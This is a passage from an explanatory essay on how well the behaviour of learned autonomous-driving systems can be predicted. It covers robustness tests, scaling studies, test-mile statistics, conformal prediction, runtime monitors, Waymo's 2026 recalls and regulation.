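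The largest losses came when the models responded too little, and the irrelevant additions did much less damage than they should have if excessive sensitivity were the main cause of failure. TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive at full speed. Some unfamiliar obstacles were clearly present in its LiDAR data, but the model did not detect them. SimLingo collided in 87 per cent of the scenarios where pedestrians walked along the lane, and its written output often mentioned a car or cyclist that did not exist. All four models drove into walls across the road, most of which had a photograph of a street on them.

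Some failures do fit the sensitivity argument, because the models reacted sharply to details that should not matter. When the researchers removed only the main warning sign from a construction site, the correct manoeuvre stayed the same, but TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were removed. It also swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way. But these failures follow from what construction sites look like in CARLA, and nobody had searched pixel by pixel to find them.

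The researchers limit their conclusions to simulation, where a small set of objects makes such shortcuts easy to learn. Real streets are more varied, which may make the shortcuts less reliable in training, so models may be less likely to learn them.

### Whether scale solves the problem

The best reason for optimism is that larger models trained on more data keep improving. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 planning models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. The lowest error they could reach with an amount of computation C followed a curve of the form

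error = aCᵇ + E

with b negative and E a floor that more computation does not lower. For the best results, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.63 and the number of training examples as C^0.44. Ten times the computation therefore calls for about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the data.

The models also improved in closed loop, where they drove in 30-second simulated scenarios chosen to be interesting and varied. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell as computation grew, again levelling off toward a lower limit. This is good evidence that scale makes planners better in general, and the comparison is much more controlled than one between unrelated models.

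More data can also come from watching other vehicles, rather than from more drives by trained drivers. In a smaller experiment, ten miles of such observations were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations from the car itself, although the same fleet had recorded both.

There is much less evidence on rare scenarios. Baniodeh and colleagues report no separate results for rare events or for cities outside the training data. They say that ordinary driving, such as going straight, dominates their data, and that they tested too narrow a range of computation to establish a law for the closed-loop results. Their models also started from lists of detected objects, so the tests don't cover cases where a camera fails to detect something unfamiliar.

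*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that a smaller imitation model gained less from additional data. Its collision and off-road rates on unseen simulated scenarios fell with more data but approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

Two of the seven learned models in the *Fail2Drive* test, Orion and SimLingo, are built on vision-language models, so they learned from large collections of images and text before they learned to drive. On the changed routes, both succeeded less often than HiP-AD, which has no language model, even though their earlier training gave them some knowledge of fallen trees and escaped animals. Orion had the smallest relative drop of the seven, but from a low starting point, and SimLingo had the second largest.

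Results on recordings of rare real scenarios are somewhat better. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compared three models that write out reasons with three that don't, without training any of them on the new data. Alpamayo 1.5, a reasoning model, had the highest average score for choice of manoeuvre, at 4.69. UniAD, which doesn't write out reasons, averaged 3.29, and its average distance from the reference path was more than three times that of Alpamayo 1.5. But another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored only 3.13. Alpamayo 1.5 and UniAD had the same median score, 3.5, so the higher average came from only some of the scenarios. Average scores between 3 and 5 correspond to driving at the wrong speed or ignoring an instruction. The models differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that reasoning caused the gain.

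Adding rare scenarios to the training data may help more than adding more of the same data. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study of 30,000 hours of driving in which a larger share of rare scenarios brought significant gains. *OpenLongTail* (2026) turns ordinary single-camera videos of unusual events into multi-camera training data, and reports that a driving model trained on this data handled rare events better in closed-loop simulation. The method still requires footage of a similar event.

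## How far behaviour in a new scenario can be predicted

No set of recordings will contain every event a car might meet, so a company has to judge in advance how its system will handle the missing ones. With good statistics, the company can estimate how often the system will fail over many trips, but it may still be unable to predict what the system will do in one particular scenario.

Suppose system A fails on one trip in 10,000, regardless of what happens on the trip. System B fails whenever a police officer directs traffic by hand, which also happens on one trip in 10,000, and never otherwise. Over a million trips, each system fails about 100 times, so you can't distinguish them by counting failures. But on a trip where an officer is directing traffic, B will fail, while A almost certainly won't.

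A trained driving network is a fixed function that gives the same output for the same input, so an engineer who has the exact sensor data from a scenario can find out what the network will do by running it. But nobody has the sensor data from a scenario that hasn't happened yet. A simulator can produce some, but somebody first has to think of the scenario, and the simulated images must resemble real ones in the ways that affect the network's output.

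### Inference from failure-free tests

If a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The retrained camera network completed all 15 of its runs on a real street, which puts the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its failure rate at 18 per cent. A network with that failure rate would still complete 15 runs in a row about once in 20 attempts. For larger numbers of runs, all without a failure, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 299 runs.

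Even the 18 per cent limit is optimistic, because the 15 runs covered five conditions with three runs each. For sun glare alone, three successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63 per cent. Runs made minutes apart also share the height of the sun and the position of the parked cars, so they provide less information than three independent runs would. The limit applies only to runs under the tested conditions.

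### Counting miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the same reasoning to deaths in 2016. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated fleet does no worse, it would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years. Estimating a death rate of this size to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, and therefore 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

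Commercial fleets have since made the first figure realistic. Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding 2 million a week, according to figures from the US vehicle safety regulator in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that rate, the total would be about 240 million miles by late November 2026, though it is probably higher because the fleet has grown. The second figure, 8.8 billion miles, would take 85 years at 2 million a week.

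Driving 275 million miles meets Kalra and Paddock's condition only if no one dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes a constant death rate, but a company changes its software several times a year and moves into new cities. Miles driven with old software in Phoenix are only indirect evidence about new software in a city with snow.

### Crash rates against human drivers

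Less serious crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same four cities from 2021 to 2024. The main obstacle, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), is that companies and human drivers report crashes differently. Companies had to report even a scraped underside, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each company report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

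By that standard, Waymo's cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The human rate was about 4 per million, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. Its injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, the true reduction in the overall crash rate could be anywhere from about 59 to 75 per cent. That range doesn't include the uncertainty from judging which crashes to count.

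This is good evidence on the first question, and it comes from outside the company. But Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied by city. Its crash rate was 76 per cent below the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent below in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent above, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Using the Phoenix result to predict San Francisco would have given a crash rate of 24 per cent of the human rate, but the actual figure was 65 per cent.

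Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied. Other companies did not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a comparable rate. The data end in 2024, before the software and incidents that led to Waymo's 2026 recalls.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses past errors to set a margin around each new prediction. Suppose a network predicts where the car ahead will be in three seconds. An engineer runs it on 999 recorded scenes that it did not train on, measures how far each prediction was from the car's real position, and sorts the 999 errors. If the 950th smallest is 1.8 metres, the system draws a circle of that radius around every new prediction, and the circle will contain the car's real position at least 95 per cent of the time.

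The proof takes a few lines. Add the new scene to the 999 old ones. If the scenes are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The chance that it ranks 950th or lower is therefore 950/1,000. In general, for n scenes and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the error with rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

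The 95 per cent coverage holds whatever the network looks like inside, even if it is highly non-linear and has an enormous Lipschitz constant. A bad network only gets a wider circle. So when the new scenes are exchangeable with the old ones, a network being highly non-linear does not mean that nobody can predict how well it will do.

A new scenario breaks this assumption. If the 999 scenes come from dry streets and the next from an icy street, the new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank. It will probably be among the largest, and it may exceed them all. Consecutive frames from one drive aren't exchangeable with frames from another drive either, so a recording with 100,000 frames may contain only a few hundred useful scenes.

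Even when the assumption holds, the 95 per cent is an average over scenes. If junctions make up a tenth of them, the circle could contain the car every time on open road and only half the time at junctions:

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%

An engineer can calculate a separate margin for a kind of scene, such as junctions, only if there are enough recordings of it.

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version in 2021 that works without exchangeability. It adjusts the working miss rate α after every prediction:

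α(next) = α(now) + γ(α(target) − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the real position fell outside the circle and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With a target of 0.05 and γ = 0.02, one miss lowers the working rate from 0.05 to 0.031, which widens the next circle. Over a long drive, the share of misses approaches 5 per cent however road conditions change. But the circle widens only after a miss, and in a new scenario the first miss may lead to a crash.

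### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is meant to warn of a failure before it happens. It runs alongside the driving network and raises an alarm when the input looks unlike the training data. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a short list of numbers and redraws the image from them. It learns to redraw familiar streets well, so a large difference between the original and the redrawn image suggests an unfamiliar scene. The engineer chooses how large the difference must be to trigger an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms.

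Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested such a monitor in 2020 on networks driving in a simulator. It predicted 77 per cent of the cases in which the car misbehaved, up to six seconds ahead. Six seconds is enough to stop a car in a city. Detectors for altered images have been less consistent, and one method, feature squeezing, had false alarm rates of up to 40 per cent.

False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose one in every 10,000 ten-second stretches of driving leads to a failure. A monitor misses 23 per cent of these and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other stretches. In a million stretches, it correctly predicts 77 failures and gives 9,999 false alarms, about 130 for each correct one. The car can't make an emergency stop for every alarm. It could slow down slightly or ask a remote operator to look, but nearly all the alarms the operator checked would be false.

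Unfamiliar scenes are also not always dangerous. In the *Fail2Drive* tests, an unusual crowd on the pavement hardly affected the driving models, although a monitor might well have flagged it. It is worse when a monitor misses a dangerous scene because its parts are familiar. An autoencoder trained on many cones and lanes may redraw a closed lane almost perfectly and raise no alarm while the car drives between the cones.

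### Explanations

People want driving networks to explain their decisions partly so that they can better predict what the networks will do. But a network that explains a stop with "pedestrian ahead" may brake for pedestrians, or it may brake when the dashboard's brake light is on and have learned to write plausible reasons. These two networks will act differently at the next crossing. Changes in the Alpamayo models' written reasons were only weakly related to changes in their paths, so those reasons would have been a poor guide to where the car would go.

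An explanation improves prediction when it leads to a rule that someone can test in a situation that is new to the network. For example, the rotation test on PlanT 2.0 confirmed one dangerous reaction without anyone needing to understand the rest of the network.

An experiment could directly measure whether a model's explanations help people predict what the car will do. Two groups of engineers would watch the same 20 drives, but only one group would see the explanations. Both would then predict the car's behaviour in 20 new scenes. If the group that saw the explanations predicts no more accurately than the other, the explanations have not helped, even if they sound convincing.

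### Waymo's recalls in 2026

The fleet with the good crash record also failed repeatedly in particular scenarios. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says that the car "may slow but not stop" for such water on faster roads, and its field for the cause is blank.

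Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding, which requires predicting floods rather than how the car will behave in them. SFist (2026) reported that about two weeks after the recall, the company suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas.

A second recall covered 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, all on 18 May. Waymo attributes the defect to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

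Nobody has shown that sensitivity to small perturbations caused any of these incidents. In the flood case, the car detected the danger but responded too weakly, which isn't a perturbation problem. Neither are wrong priorities. A failure to recognise a construction zone could in principle depend on small details of the image, and neither recall report has enough technical detail to rule that out. But 12 of the 13 construction-zone events fell on two days, which suggests that many cars with the same software mishandled the same kind of scene. Errors that needed a rare arrangement of pixel values would probably have been spread over more days.

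The clustering also means that a fleet's failures aren't statistically independent. If one car misreads a closure, the next car to arrive may well misread it too, so a fleet can go a month without a failure and then have seven in a day.

Waymo updated the software on all affected vehicles by 29 June. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority, and slow the car when it might be in one. In November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 November, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, noting that the new incidents came after the corrective actions for the May incidents.

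*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the company filed two more recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One again concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet. The other followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A test of whether the car obeys hand signals could have recorded a success if it had ended before the view was blocked.

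Waymo's cars showed a similar pattern with school buses. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped buses with flashing red lights. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall fix had worked, because most of the known violations happened after it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

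So engineers could predict fairly well that a failure would recur in similar scenes, but much less well which of those scenes a software fix would cover. How much each fix helped is unknown, because the recall reports list the closures that cars entered but not the ones they correctly avoided. Thirteen entries would be a low failure rate if the cars met 20,000 closures, but a very high one if they met 50.

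These failures hardly show up in crash statistics. Waymo reported no collisions in the freeway closures that led to the November recall and, according to NPR, no injuries from the school bus incidents. A fleet can have a crash rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers and still drive past a bus while a child is in the road.

### What regulators and standards ask for

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of automated vehicles about a pattern of interference with emergency responders. NHTSA had recorded several cases in which driverless cars entered active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. "Emergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", Morrison wrote, and a car that can't detect and respond to them has a "functional insufficiency".

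A simple calculation supports his claim. If a car comes across an emergency scene once every 100,000 miles, a typical American driver would see one every seven or eight years, while a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week would encounter 20 a week.

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. It calls such a shortcoming a "functional insufficiency". The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. To meet it, a company has to show that the known hazardous scenarios carry an acceptable risk, then search for unknown ones until it can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated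 use. Neither standard requires a formal proof about the network or sets a number of test miles, and both are voluntary in the United States.

Federal rules do not yet fill the gap. The vehicle standards in force mostly cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, and carmakers certify their own compliance. By July 2026, NHTSA had announced efforts to create safety standards for automated vehicles, and *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable, described federal rulemaking as still under way. In *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance*, the agency also asked for comments on interim guidance for exemptions that allow commercial deployment.

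A federal performance standard would have to set objective requirements, which in practice means defined tests with a pass mark. Such tests would be useful because a car that fails a standard flood or lane-closure test should not be on the road. But developers would train for the published tests. The learned models in *Fail2Drive* succeeded nearly a quarter less often when familiar routes changed, so passing a published test would be weaker evidence that a car can handle variations of it.

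California's rules of April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before a company can apply to deploy light vehicles, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. This much testing can identify a very bad system, but it can't show that a system drives as well as a person. At the human rate of about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles in the IIHS study, an average driver would complete 50,000 miles without such a crash 82 per cent of the time, and a system that crashed four times as often would do so 45 per cent of the time.

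The DMV's condition for lifting the freeway ban is closer to the second question, because Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need the car to handle about 3,000 in a row without a mistake, and those closures would have to vary as much as real ones do.
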